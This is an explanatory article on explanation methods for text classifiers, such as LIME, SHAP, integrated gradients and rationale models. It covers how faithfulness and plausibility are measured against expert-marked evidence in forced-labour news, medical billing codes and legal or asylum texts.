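# Explanations of text classifiers for expert auditors, and how domain experts evaluate them

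## Text classifiers, auditors and the explanations they are shown

A text classifier is a model that assigns one or more labels to a piece of text. Examples include spam filters and software that flags social media posts as abusive or contract clauses as unfair. Most classifiers in use today are neural networks, which contain millions or billions of numbers but no statement of why a text received its label. Researchers have therefore built methods that explain a label, for example by marking a few words in the text or generating a sentence of justification.

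Auditors are an obvious audience for these explanations, but the word "auditor" covers two jobs. A document auditor checks documents or cases and uses the classifier as an aid. She might be a labour inspector who reads news reports for signs of forced labour, or a lawyer who reviews leases. She is usually a domain expert, meaning someone trained in the subject of the documents but not necessarily in machine learning, and she makes decisions about individual documents. A model auditor checks whether the classifier makes errors, is biased or relies on forbidden reasons, and decides whether anyone should use it.

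When the classifier flags a report, the document auditor needs evidence for that case. She wants to know which passage to read, and cares less about how the classifier found it. The model auditor needs the reasons the classifier actually used, including odd ones, because those are what he is looking for. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, similarly distinguished trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed. One of their classifiers sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and reached 94% accuracy on messages held back from training. Explanations of single predictions showed a problem that the accuracy figure could not, which was that the classifier relied on words unrelated to either subject, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99%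 of those belonged to the Atheism class.

The two jobs may also need explanations of different scope. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, separate local explanations, which give the reasons for one decision, from global ones, which describe a model's general patterns. They suggest that someone who must justify a decision needs local explanations, while someone looking for bias may need global ones. When Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, compared the two, users found global explanations more satisfying and trustworthy but less practical. A model auditor can also form a general picture by reading many local explanations, and Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a procedure for picking a small, representative set of cases to read.

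### One prediction, six explanations

Take an invented news report:

> *Harbour Gazette.* Forty migrant workers at a fish-processing plant have had no pay since March, three of them said. The plant manager collected their passports the day they arrived and keeps them in a locked office. The company said it will pay the wages next month.

The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labour standards, lists 11 indicators of forced labour, including withholding of wages and retention of identity documents. A research corpus of 989 news articles is labelled with these indicators. Suppose a classifier assigns both "withholding of wages" and "retention of identity documents" to the report, and gives the second label a probability of 0.90. An auditor might see any of the following as an explanation of the second label.

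| Type | What the auditor sees |
|---|---|
| Highlights | The words "passports", "collected" and "locked" in colour, darker where the score is higher |
| Rationale | "The plant manager collected their passports on the day they arrived and keeps them in a locked office." |
| Free-text explanation | "The employer holds the workers' passports, so they are not free to leave." |
| Structured explanation | Holder: "the plant manager". Document: "their passports". Means of control: "keeps them in a locked office". |
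| Similar training example | An earlier report with the same label, about a farm owner who kept fruit pickers' identity cards in a safe |
| Counterfactual explanation | The same report with "and returned them the same afternoon" in place of "and keeps them in a locked office"; the probability falls to 0.15 and the label disappears |

Highlights and rationales both use only words from the report. Highlights are words or passages that a method scores as important to the prediction, while a rationale is a passage that a person or a model chooses as the reason for the label. *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) calls such explanations extractive and free-text ones abstractive. The free-text explanation in the table adds a claim about whether the workers can leave, which the report never mentions. An inspector may find this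 inference helpful because it connects the passports to forced labour, but she has to check it herself.

A structured explanation labels passages by the part each plays in a rule, so an inspector can see what is missing. If the report had mentioned only that the manager collected the passports, the explanation would show no passage for the means of control, and the inspector would know to ask about it.

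*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) describes explanations made up of the training examples that influenced a prediction. A training report can closely resemble the new report without having much influence on how it was classified. The counterfactual explanation is the only one in the table that contains a checkable fact about the classifier's behaviour, because anyone with access can run the changed text through the classifier. It doesn't show which other changes would have had the same effect. Madsen and colleagues also describe a general trade-off in which more abstract explanations tend to be easier for people to understand but may reflect the model less accurately.

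### How a method computes highlights

The most direct way to learn which words matter is to remove some and see what happens. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, does this systematically:

1. Make many copies of the report, say 5,000, and delete a random selection of words from each.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability it gives to the label.
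3. Give more weight to the copies that are closest to the original.
4. Fit a simple linear formula that predicts the probability from which words are present, and allow only a handful of words to count.
5. Show those words as highlights. A positive weight means that the word pushed towards the label, and a negative weight that it pushed away.

LIME fits the formula $g$ by minimising $L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$. Here $f$ is the classifier, $L$ is the squared error between $g$ and $f$ over the copies, $\pi_x$ weights each copy by its closeness to the report $x$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty that keeps the number of words small.

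LIME needs no access to the inside of the classifier, so it works with any of them. But it describes the classifier's behaviour only around this one report, and only as a sum of separate word effects. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that there may be no faithful explanation of this form where the real behaviour is far from a sum. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the fitting process has sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Deleting words also produces mangled sentences, and Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that the classifier's training data may not have contained anything like them.

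Gradient methods do use the model's internal workings. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the gradient measures how fast the output changes when one of those numbers changes slightly. If a tiny change to the embedding of "passports" would change the probability a lot, "passports" gets a high score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows how this can fail, using a network with a single input. The output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets a score of zero even though it is responsible for the whole output. Something similar can happen with the news report if the evidence is so strong that a small change to any one word barely affects the probability.

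Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline $x'$ (for text, an embedding of zeros), moves in small steps towards the real input $x$, and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores then add up to the difference between the classifier's output on the report and its output on the baseline. The method gets each word's score by summing the scores of all the numbers in that word's embedding (*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, 2021).

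Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made them the basis of SHAP, a widely used family of methods. Suppose that only two phrases in a report matter, "collected their passports" and "in a locked office". The classifier gives the label a probability of 0.10 with neither phrase, 0.50 with only the passport phrase, 0.20 with only the office phrase, and 0.90 with both. Adding the passport phrase first raises the probability by 0.40, and adding it second raises it by 0.70, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.55. The office phrase adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, so its value is 0.25. The two values sum to 0.80, the full rise from 0.10 to 0.90. Scoring each phrase by how far the probability falls when it alone is deleted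 from the full report would give 0.70 and 0.40, which sum to 1.10, more than the full rise.

For a set $F$ of words, the general formula averages the effect of word $i$ over every subset $S$ of the others:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

Lundberg and Lee show that, among methods that give each word a score and add the scores up, only Shapley values meet three conditions: the scores sum to the output, an absent word scores zero, and a word's score does not fall if the model changes so that the word contributes more. Calculating these values exactly requires every subset of the words, and the number of subsets doubles with each word, so twenty words give more than a million. SHAP therefore estimates the values. Its best-known version, like LIME, fits a linear formula to copies of the text with parts removed,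 but it weights the copies differently.

These methods can give different explanations without any of them being faulty. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, while Shapley values split it evenly between the two. The researchers call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". An inspector who switches methods may therefore see different words highlighted in the same report, even though the classifier and its prediction have not changed.

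### Explanations that the model supplies itself

LIME, gradients and SHAP are post-hoc methods, applied to a finished classifier after it has made its prediction. Another approach is to build a model that selects its own rationale first. One component reads the whole report and picks out, say, the sentence about the passports. A second component receives only that sentence and assigns the label. This gives the model auditor a guarantee that no post-hoc method offers, since the second component cannot have used the name of the newspaper if that name was not in its input. But the guarantee covers only what went into the labelling step. As Herrewijnen and colleagues observe, it does not explain how the second component got from the sentence to the label. It also does not explain why the first component chose that sentence.

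A large language model can write a label and its reasons in one reply, but those reasons may not be what led to the label. The model writes them as it writes all its text, by continuing with likely words, and it has learned from many justifications that people wrote. "The employer holds the workers' passports" is a likely thing to write next to this label whether or not the passports led to it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, made the same point about an earlier design, in which a separate text generator learned from human explanations to justify a classifier's decisions. Nothing in the training tied the generator's sentences to what the classifier had done.

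Some evidence supports the explanations that models give of their own answers. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, asked four language models to classify film reviews and forced-labour news and then to quote the words that supported their answer. Masking those words weakened the models' preference for their answer at least as much as masking the words that people had marked, especially over the first tenth of the text. However, they tested only correct answers and masked the quoted words in an order chosen to weaken that preference the most. The effect was weaker when the order was random. They also tested only quoted words, and explanations in free sentences are harder to test this way.

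### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation's plausibility is how much it makes sense to people or matches the evidence they would give, while its faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model used to reach its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg criticized researchers for often conflating the two and argued for keeping them strictly separate.

Suppose a second classifier also gives the news report a probability of 0.90, but for a different reason. The *Harbour Gazette* once ran a long campaign about confiscated passports, so nearly all of its reports in the training data carried the label. Deleting the sentence about the passports lowers the probability only to 0.86, while deleting the newspaper's name lowers it to 0.30. Highlighting "collected their passports" would therefore be plausible but unfaithful to this classifier. The faithful highlight would be "Harbour Gazette", which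 is implausible. The model auditor needs to see the newspaper's name, but for this report the inspector is better served by the passports, which are real evidence that she can read and confirm.

The next report from the *Gazette* is about a travel agent who collects customers' passports to arrange their visas. The classifier flags it, and a fluent explanation again points to the passports. If the auditor believes that the classifier uses this kind of evidence, she will trust the flag more than she should. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes that the explanation describes the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

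Researchers disagree about how much plausibility should count. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue, because a convincing explanation convinces people whether or not the model is right. Herrewijnen and colleagues allow that for users without technical training, an explanation's human-friendliness may matter much more than its faithfulness. The answer depends largely on whether the reader takes the explanation as a claim about the document or about the model. An inspector can check that a passage is about passports, but her expertise in labour law won't help her check whether the classifier made its decision because of that passage.

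Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful, because a person who understood the model would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can improve users' decisions without being faithful. They imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights would show how the model reached its prediction. Tests of faithfulness therefore change the text, typically by removing either the highlighted words or everything else, and measure how much the prediction changes.

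The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes such tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. In *EvalxNLP*, Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) ran eight highlighting methods on film reviews, and three different methods came first across their four measures of faithfulness. SHAP agreed best, by a small margin, with the passages that people had marked, but it led on none of the four measures. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no method will ever be completely faithful, and want researchers to ask how faithful a method is for a particular task and kind of text.

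### Three levels of evaluation

Evidence about explanations also varies in how closely it reflects an auditor's work. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal measure as a proxy for quality and involves no people. In human-grounded evaluation, people, who can be lay people, do a simplified task, such as choosing the better of two explanations or reading an explanation and guessing what the model predicted. In application-grounded evaluation, people, ideally domain experts, do the real task or a shortened version of it, and researchers measure whether they find more errors or make better decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that explanations written by humans are an important baseline at this level. Application-grounded evaluation is slow and expensive, and Madsen and colleagues note that it is rare in research on language models.

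Deletion tests belong to the first level. Comparisons between a model's highlights and passages that experts marked in advance measure plausibility, and they also belong to the first level because the experts never see the highlights. Ratings by professionals, even judges or doctors, belong to the second level because rating an explanation is not the task it is meant to support. Experiments in which lawyers check contracts or moderators rule on posts reach the third level if researchers measure the decisions themselves, including how often people accept a wrong prediction. The same experiments usually belong to the second level when lay people replace the professionals.

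Studies of model auditing can belong to any of the three levels, depending on who looks for the fault and how realistic the search is. Ribeiro and colleagues ran a second-level test when they asked non-experts to use explanations to pick the better of two classifiers. Interviews with staff who use a working system fit none of the levels because, although they come from the real setting, they don't compare the work with the same work done without explanations.

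## Comparing model explanations with the evidence experts mark

One way to measure plausibility is to have experts label a set of documents in advance and mark the passages that justify each label. Researchers then run a model on the same documents and score its explanations by how closely they match the marked passages. The marking is slow and expensive, but researchers can reuse it to score any number of models without going back to the experts.

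### Turning marks into scores

Suppose an inspector labels the *Harbour Gazette* report with "retention of identity documents" and marks two passages as evidence: "The plant manager collected their passports" and "keeps them in a locked office". A model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Here each word is one token, so the inspector has marked 12 tokens. The model marks one passage of 10 tokens, "The plant manager collected their passports the day they arrived". The inspector also marked the first six of these.

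Mendez Guzman, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2024), in *Towards Explainable Multi-Label Text Classification*, compare such passages by intersection over union (IoU), the number of tokens that both marked divided by the number that either marked. If $h$ is the set of tokens that the person marked and $z$ the set that the model marked,

$$\mathrm{IoU}(h, z) = \frac{|h \cap z|}{|h \cup z|}$$

Here the overlap is 6/16, or 0.375. The researchers count a rationale as a match only if the overlap is above 0.5, so this one is a miss, even though the model found the passports. Rationales of 12 and 10 tokens must share at least eight to match. The plausibility score for a label is the F1 score of these matches, which combines the share of the model's rationales that match a human one with the share of human rationales that match one of the model's. It runs from 0 to 1, and the researchers average it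 over all labels, giving common labels more weight.

The same paper measures faithfulness by deletion, which requires no expert. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the model gives the label on the full text, $m(z)$ the probability on the rationale alone, and $m(x \setminus z)$ the probability on the text without the rationale. Then

$$\text{sufficiency} = 1 - \max(0,\; m(x) - m(z))$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \max(0,\; m(x) - m(x \setminus z))$$

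Sufficiency and comprehensiveness both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Suppose the model gives the label a probability of 0.90 on the full report, 0.82 on the rationale's ten tokens alone and 0.55 on the report without them. Sufficiency is 1 − (0.90 − 0.82) = 0.92, so the rationale is almost enough to produce the label by itself. Comprehensiveness is only 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35, because the rest of the report, which still mentions the locked office, also supports the label. The ten tokens therefore score very well on sufficiency even though they fail to match the inspector's evidence.

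These definitions vary between papers. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) uses "sufficiency" for the drop itself, so lower scores are better in its results.

### The forced-labour corpus and its rationale model

The forced-labour corpus mentioned earlier, *RaFoLa* (Mendez Guzman, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2022), contains marks of this kind. Its 989 English articles come from the International Labour Organization's newsroom and two databases on trafficking and human rights in business. Two annotators decided which of the 11 indicators each article contained and marked the phrases or sentences that supported each one. They found at least one indicator in only 43% of the articles, and retention of identity documents in only 31 articles.

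Domain experts from universities and NGOs advised on the labelling scheme, but the annotators may not have been experts. Both had Master's degrees, and they independently annotated the first 100 articles, partly to familiarise themselves with the topic. On those articles, their labels agreed with an F1 score of 0.81 and their rationales with an F1 score of 0.73, using the same rule that an overlap must exceed 0.5. After that, only one of them read each article. A second release has 2,800 articles, and the 2024 paper describes its annotators as "researchers and domain experts".

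Mendez Guzman and colleagues used the second release to train a model that selects a rationale before it assigns a label. Its selection component gives every token a separate probability for each indicator. There are too many possible selections to try, so training samples some at random and makes those that led to good predictions more likely to be selected again. Penalties on the number of selected words and the gaps between them push the model towards a few short phrases. The researchers trained one version on the labels alone and another with an added penalty for differences between the selected tokens and the human rationales.

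They built both versions on seven pretrained language models, and XLNet, a model from 2019, gave the best results overall:

| XLNet version | Labels only | Labels and human rationales | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for the labels | 0.58 | 0.64 | +6 | +10% |
| Plausibility | 0.19 | 0.22 | +3 | +16% |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.32 | 0.36 | +4 | +13% |
| Sufficiency | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 | 0% |

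The paper's abstract gives the first three improvements as 10%, 15% and 4%. These figures can't be compared directly, because the first two are relative gains and the third is a gain in percentage points. Measured in percentage points, plausibility improved the least of the three.

Agreement between the model's rationales and the human ones also remained low. The best model scored 0.22, while the two annotators of the first release had matched each other at 0.73. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of articles and average over the labels differently, but the gap is large. The matching rule may account for some of it. The model's rationales were 37% shorter than the human ones on average, and the better ones often lay entirely inside the human passage. The rule counts such a rationale as a miss if it is at most half as long as the human one. Other model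 rationales shared no words with the human passage.

The results also varied widely between indicators. Plausibility was 0.48 for debt bondage but 0.08 for withholding of wages and 0.04 for retention of identity documents, the two labels in the *Harbour Gazette* example. The researchers attributed such differences to the number of articles available for each indicator and to how distinctive its language is. The model could also predict an indicator accurately while its evidence matched the experts' poorly. For restriction of movement, its F1 score was 0.90 but its plausibility was 0.14, so an inspector could have relied on that label most of the time and still have seen evidence that she would not have marked herself.

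Sufficiency is less informative about this model than it might seem, because the component that assigns the labels trains only on selected tokens and should therefore predict well from them. Comprehensiveness is more informative, and a score of 0.36 means that the articles usually contained other support for the label outside the rationale. These scores come from models that are now several years old, and later ones may do much better. The more lasting result is that a model can assign the correct label without its evidence matching what the experts marked.

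### Asking language models to quote their evidence

Besides running deletion tests, Brandl and Eberle compared the words their four language models quoted as evidence with the human rationales in the first release of RaFoLa. The models were small and open-weight, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the comparison covered the four most common indicators. The researchers gave each model the definition of one indicator at a time and asked it for evidence only if it had correctly said that the article contained some.

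They measured agreement token by token with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of tokens on which person and model agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each had marked the same number of tokens at random. The correction matters because most of an article is not evidence. Suppose the inspector marks 12 tokens and the model marks 10 in a text of 100 tokens. They agree on 90 tokens, but 84 of those are tokens that neither marked. Chance alone would give agreement of 0.804, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or about 0.49. By the usual conventions that is moderate agreement, although the same pair of passages counts as a miss under the overlap rule. The kappa scores therefore can't be compared with the plausibility of 0.22 for XLNet.

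For short film reviews in English, kappa was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. For forced labour, it depended heavily on the indicator. Across the four models, kappa ranged from 0.12 to 0.17 for abuse of vulnerability, from 0.19 to 0.27 for abusive working and living conditions, from 0.27 to 0.41 for physical and sexual violence, and from 0.21 to 0.48 for excessive overtime. Evidence of overtime or violence tends to contain obvious words such as "hours" or "sexual". Vulnerability is more often implicit, and the most frequent words in its rationales, such as "workers" and "labour", occur throughout the corpus.

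Gemma3 quoted evidence closest to the human marks overall, but it was the worst of the four models at detecting abuse of vulnerability, with an F1 score of 0.25. Both results are possible because the comparison covers only the articles that each model classified correctly. The kappa scores therefore describe the models' explanations at their best, while an auditor would also see explanations of wrong answers.

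Brandl and Eberle ran post-hoc methods on the same models and found that the methods picked out quite different words. Among the most influential tokens were dates, names of news agencies such as Reuters, the word "By" at the head of an article, and the invisible markers for the start of a text. Such highlights would be useless to an inspector. A model auditor might be interested in the news agencies, since they could indicate a shortcut like the newspaper's name in the *Gazette* example. But the researchers note that models need the markers for internal processing, so a high score for a marker need not indicate a fault.

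### Evidence for billing codes

In medical coding, the experts who mark the evidence are professional coders. Hospitals translate each patient's records into codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), mainly for billing. The American version of its tenth edition has about 69,000 diagnosis codes. Software that suggests codes has to explain its suggestions by showing the text that supports them.

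Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023) published *MDACE*, the first open collection of such evidence. They hired two teams of two professional coders, one for inpatient stays and one for doctors' fees. The inpatient team coded 302 patient charts and marked 3,934 pieces of evidence, stopping once they had enough to justify a code, as coders normally do at work. The doctors' fees team tried to mark every piece of evidence, and completed 52 of those charts with 5,563 marks. The marks average about two tokens, and many are just the name of a condition or its abbreviation, such as "HTN" for hypertension.

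The first models tested this way did well on single-word evidence but poorly on longer phrases. Training a model to highlight the text that coders had marked raised its token-level F1 score on discharge summaries from 0.36 to 0.43. In a sample of 50 pieces of evidence, the trained model exactly reproduced 30 of the 33 single words, such as "asthma", but only 3 of the 17 longer phrases. It often found part of a longer phrase, such as "peptic" in "peptic ulcer disease".

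Because marks are expensive, researchers have tried to train models without them. Edin, Maistro and colleagues (2024), in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, report explanations at least as good as those of a model trained on marked evidence. Their method multiplies two scores for each token, one from the model's attention weights and one from its gradients. They also trained the models in ways that reduce the influence of irrelevant tokens. However, Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Evidence*, point out that the method still used the coders' marks to decide how high a token must score to count as evidence.

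Beckh and colleagues looked more closely at what these models highlight, using 61 discharge summaries. The best model, which had trained on marked evidence, highlighted at least one of the coders' tokens in about 80% of cases, but exact matches were much rarer. When the model and coders shared no tokens, two of the researchers compared the phrases and judged that about half had the same meaning, often because the record mentioned the condition more than once. These two had only basic medical knowledge and judged the phrases without their context, so the proportion is uncertain. Still, strict scoring counts many usable highlights as failures.

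More recently, Li and colleagues had annotators with medical degrees mark the evidence for ICD codes already assigned to 150 discharge summaries. They then gave a large language model, Gemini 2-Flash, each summary with one of its codes at a time and asked for the supporting passages. Its token-level F1 score was 0.30, or 0.37 if the same words elsewhere in the text also counted. Highlights from the attention weights of three older coding models scored below 0.10, but the comparison was uneven because each older model highlighted 200 tokens per code, while the annotators had marked only about 13 on average. Even highlights that covered every mark would have scored roughly 0.12. One of the older models still scored only 0.08 to 0.10 on the most frequent codes when it highlighted 50 tokens.

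When the researchers showed Gemini the annotators' marks from five other summaries, its score for hypertension doubled from 0.27 to 0.54. Gemini could presumably already recognize hypertension, so much of the improvement probably came from learning the annotators' habits, such as how long a passage to mark. A low score can therefore result from unfamiliarity with the annotators' conventions as well as from poor evidence.

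*From Documents to Spans* (2026) reports a much higher figure, but for an easier test. A language model extracted evidence for codes, and human evaluators judged about 97% of a sample of 4,645 passages to be plausible. The figure excludes passages that a language model had already rejected in an automatic check. The evaluators also only had to accept or reject each passage, and two people can accept the same passage even if neither would have marked it first.

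### When experts mark different evidence

All of these scores treat one set of marks as the right answer, but experts often disagree about the evidence. Before the main work on MDACE began, the two coders in each team independently annotated the same three charts. Cheng and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, on which 1 is perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.53 for the inpatient team and 0.24 for the team looking for all the evidence.

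The coders disagreed partly because they marked the same fact in different places and some recorded optional codes that others left out. One member of the second team also lacked experience. The coders then reviewed each other's work, and their supervisor settled any remaining disputes, after which agreement rose to 0.97 and 0.96. *Code Like Humans* (2025), which uses MDACE to test a coding system, gives only these later figures and calls agreement high. They measure what the coders accepted after discussion, and two coders working alone would agree much less.

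The two teams also differed in the evidence they marked. Beckh and colleagues checked the 331 codes that both teams had assigned to the same notes. The evidence one team considered sufficient should normally fall within the complete evidence marked by the other, but by a strict test this was true for only 55 of the codes.

Annotators in other fields also have trouble agreeing. Three people who marked evidence for and against claims about climate change for Brandl and Eberle had an average kappa of 0.36. In Li and colleagues' study, a second annotator marked some of the codes in 13 summaries. The two annotators reached an F1 score of 0.53 on tokens and 0.32 on whole passages, so they agreed better on where the evidence was than on where it began and ended. Gemini's initial 0.30 looks less poor compared with 0.53 than with a perfect 1.

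Some disagreements are about what counts as evidence. Beckh and colleagues found that some models highlighted the drug acyclovir as well as the word "shingles", and they doubt that a drug should count. Doctors can prescribe one drug for several conditions, and a drug given after a diagnosis doesn't explain the diagnosis. But Li and colleagues deliberately included medications as indirect evidence, so a highlight that is correct on their corpus could be marked as an error on the other.

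The annotators' marks also show why their exact profession matters. For the code "long term (current) use of anticoagulants", the annotators marked passages mentioning aspirin and Plavix, which are antiplatelet drugs with their own codes. A professional coder might well have rejected those passages. Brandl and Eberle similarly suggest that legal scholars might have marked different passages for forced labour.

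Sometimes the experts dispute the label itself, and then a model has no valid evidence to give for it. The inpatient coders of MDACE confirmed only 45% of the codes the hospital had originally assigned. Cheng and colleagues suggest that missing surgical notes and changes in coding rules may explain much of the difference. Li and colleagues' annotators also found codes with no support in the text, which the researchers attribute mostly to mistakes in the original coding. In *From Documents to Spans*, a language model found no evidence for about a fifth of the codes it examined.

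Researchers can reduce these problems. Cheng and colleagues also report scores that accept the right words anywhere in the document, which helps when a record mentions hypertension four times and the coder marked it once. Beckh and colleagues accept highlights within ten tokens of the coder's mark, assuming that directing a coder to the right part of the page is often enough. Several independent sets of marks would help more, because a model could then get credit for evidence chosen by any competent expert, but they would cost several times as much as one set.

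### Good matches and wrong predictions

Even perfect agreement with experts would not show what the model relied on. The classifier that relied on the name of the *Harbour Gazette* would still get the best possible overlap score, 1.0, if its explanation highlighted exactly the passages that the inspector marked.

The same problem arises in practice with Gemini's evidence for billing codes, which had the highest plausibility in Li and colleagues' comparison. Gemini looked for support for codes already in the records and did not assign them itself, so its answers could not be faithful or unfaithful to any classification. A document auditor may find such a search tool very useful, but it would be a mistake to assume that its output explains why another model suggested the code.

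Some newer systems collect the evidence before they assign a code. In *KREL* (2026), a language model compares candidate codes with passages that the system has already located, and rates each code it checks as supported, possible or not supported. This ties the code more closely to the evidence. But the model also reads the complete clinical note at that step, so text outside those passages can influence its answer. A model whose second component sees only the rationale prevents this.

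For an auditor, the most serious gap is that these comparisons leave out wrong predictions. Experts mark evidence only for the labels they consider correct, so when a model suggests a wrong code, there are no marks to compare with its explanation. A model could therefore score well on every corpus described here while producing persuasive evidence for its mistakes. Beckh and colleagues' scores exclude wrongly suggested codes, which are the ones a document auditor most needs to catch. The scores do include correct codes that the model failed to suggest, and these made up more than a third of the 586 cases. Beckh and colleagues recommend that researchers at least report how many wrong suggestions they have left out.

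The experts in these comparisons also never use the explanations to do their work. A highlight might help an inspector read a report faster even if it overlaps too little with the expert's marks to count as a match, and she might ignore a perfect match because she had already seen the passage. Mendez Guzman and colleagues acknowledge that plausibility and faithfulness scores may not capture how useful an explanation is, and suggest user studies. In *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes* (2022), six certified coders saw finished explanations, but they rated how informative the passages were and did not use them to code a chart.

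## Professionals' ratings of explanations

In a rating study, professionals read explanations and rate them, often from 1 to 5. By contrast, most of the experts who marked evidence for forced labour or billing codes never saw a model's explanation. Ratings can reflect qualities that overlap scores miss, such as whether an explanation is readable or whether a passage that nobody marked is still good evidence. But the meaning of a rating depends on the question, and researchers have asked professionals several different ones.

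Górski and Ramakrishna (2021), in *Explainable artificial intelligence, lawyer's perspective*, asked legal professionals to judge how accurately Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP explained the predictions of a legal text classifier. The participants also said what qualities they thought a legal decision system should have and what "explainable AI" meant to them. The researchers treated this second part as a pilot for a larger study of lawyers' opinions.

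Grad-CAM comes from image recognition and works on convolutional neural networks. In a text classifier of this type, each of many filters slides along the text and responds to certain short sequences of words. Grad-CAM records how strongly filter $k$ responds at position $i$, written $A_i^k$, and uses gradients to calculate a weight $\alpha_k$ for how much the filter matters to the label. The score at position $i$ is then

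$$\max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k A_i^k\Big)$$

The result is usually a heatmap, in which darker colours mark words with higher scores.

A lawyer can't see the filters, so she can judge only whether the dark words are good legal reasons for the label. Her rating also mixes the quality of the explanation method with the quality of the classifier. An earlier paper, *Towards Grad-CAM Based Explainability in a Legal Text Processing Pipeline* (Górski, Ramakrishna and Nowosielski, 2020), applied Grad-CAM to classifiers that sorted sentences from decisions on veterans' disability claims into roles such as evidence or reasoning. The classifiers differed in how they turned words into numbers. One was 70% accurate and another 84%, and Grad-CAM highlighted different words for the two. The average overlap was 0.30, counting only words that scored at least half the maximum. A lawyer who gives a heatmap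 a low mark may therefore have noticed a weakness in the classifier, even if Grad-CAM described the classifier well.

### Heatmaps of asylum decisions

Jahromi, Muddamsetty and colleagues (2024), in *SIDU-TXT*, had experts in asylum law compare three kinds of heatmap. One came from their own method, SIDU-TXT, which also uses the filters of a convolutional network:

1. Turn each filter's responses into a mask that keeps the words where the response is strong and blanks out the rest.
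2. Run the classifier on each masked text.
3. Give a mask more weight if the prediction stays close to the one for the full text, and if it differs from the predictions for the other masks.
4. Combine the ten masks with the highest weights into a heatmap.

If $P$ is the prediction for the full text, $P_i$ the prediction for masked text $i$, and $\sigma$ a setting that controls how strictly the method punishes differences, the weight of mask $i$ is

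$$W_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert P - P_i \rVert}{2\sigma^2}\right) \cdot \sum_j \lVert P_i - P_j \rVert$$

The researchers first tested SIDU-TXT on a classifier of film reviews. They ran a deletion test, in which the classifier's confidence should fall quickly, and an insertion test, which adds words in order of their scores and should make confidence rise quickly. They also compared the heatmaps with sentences that four people had marked in 50 reviews.

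| Film reviews | SIDU-TXT | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| F1 against marked sentences | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

SIDU-TXT came first on all three measures, but its lead disappeared when the experts looked at asylum cases. For these cases, the researchers trained a convolutional network on files from the Danish Refugee Appeals Board to predict whether the Board would grant or reject a claim. The collection holds 14,987 files from 1995 to 2021. The network's F1 score of 0.83 is less impressive than it sounds because the Board rejected 83% of the claims.

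Three researchers with academic and practical experience of asylum law then examined heatmaps for three files averaging 5,000 words. They saw the heatmaps in random order and didn't know which method had produced each one. They assessed how well each heatmap explained the prediction and whether it highlighted legally relevant material, such as the grounds for the claim and the credibility of the evidence.

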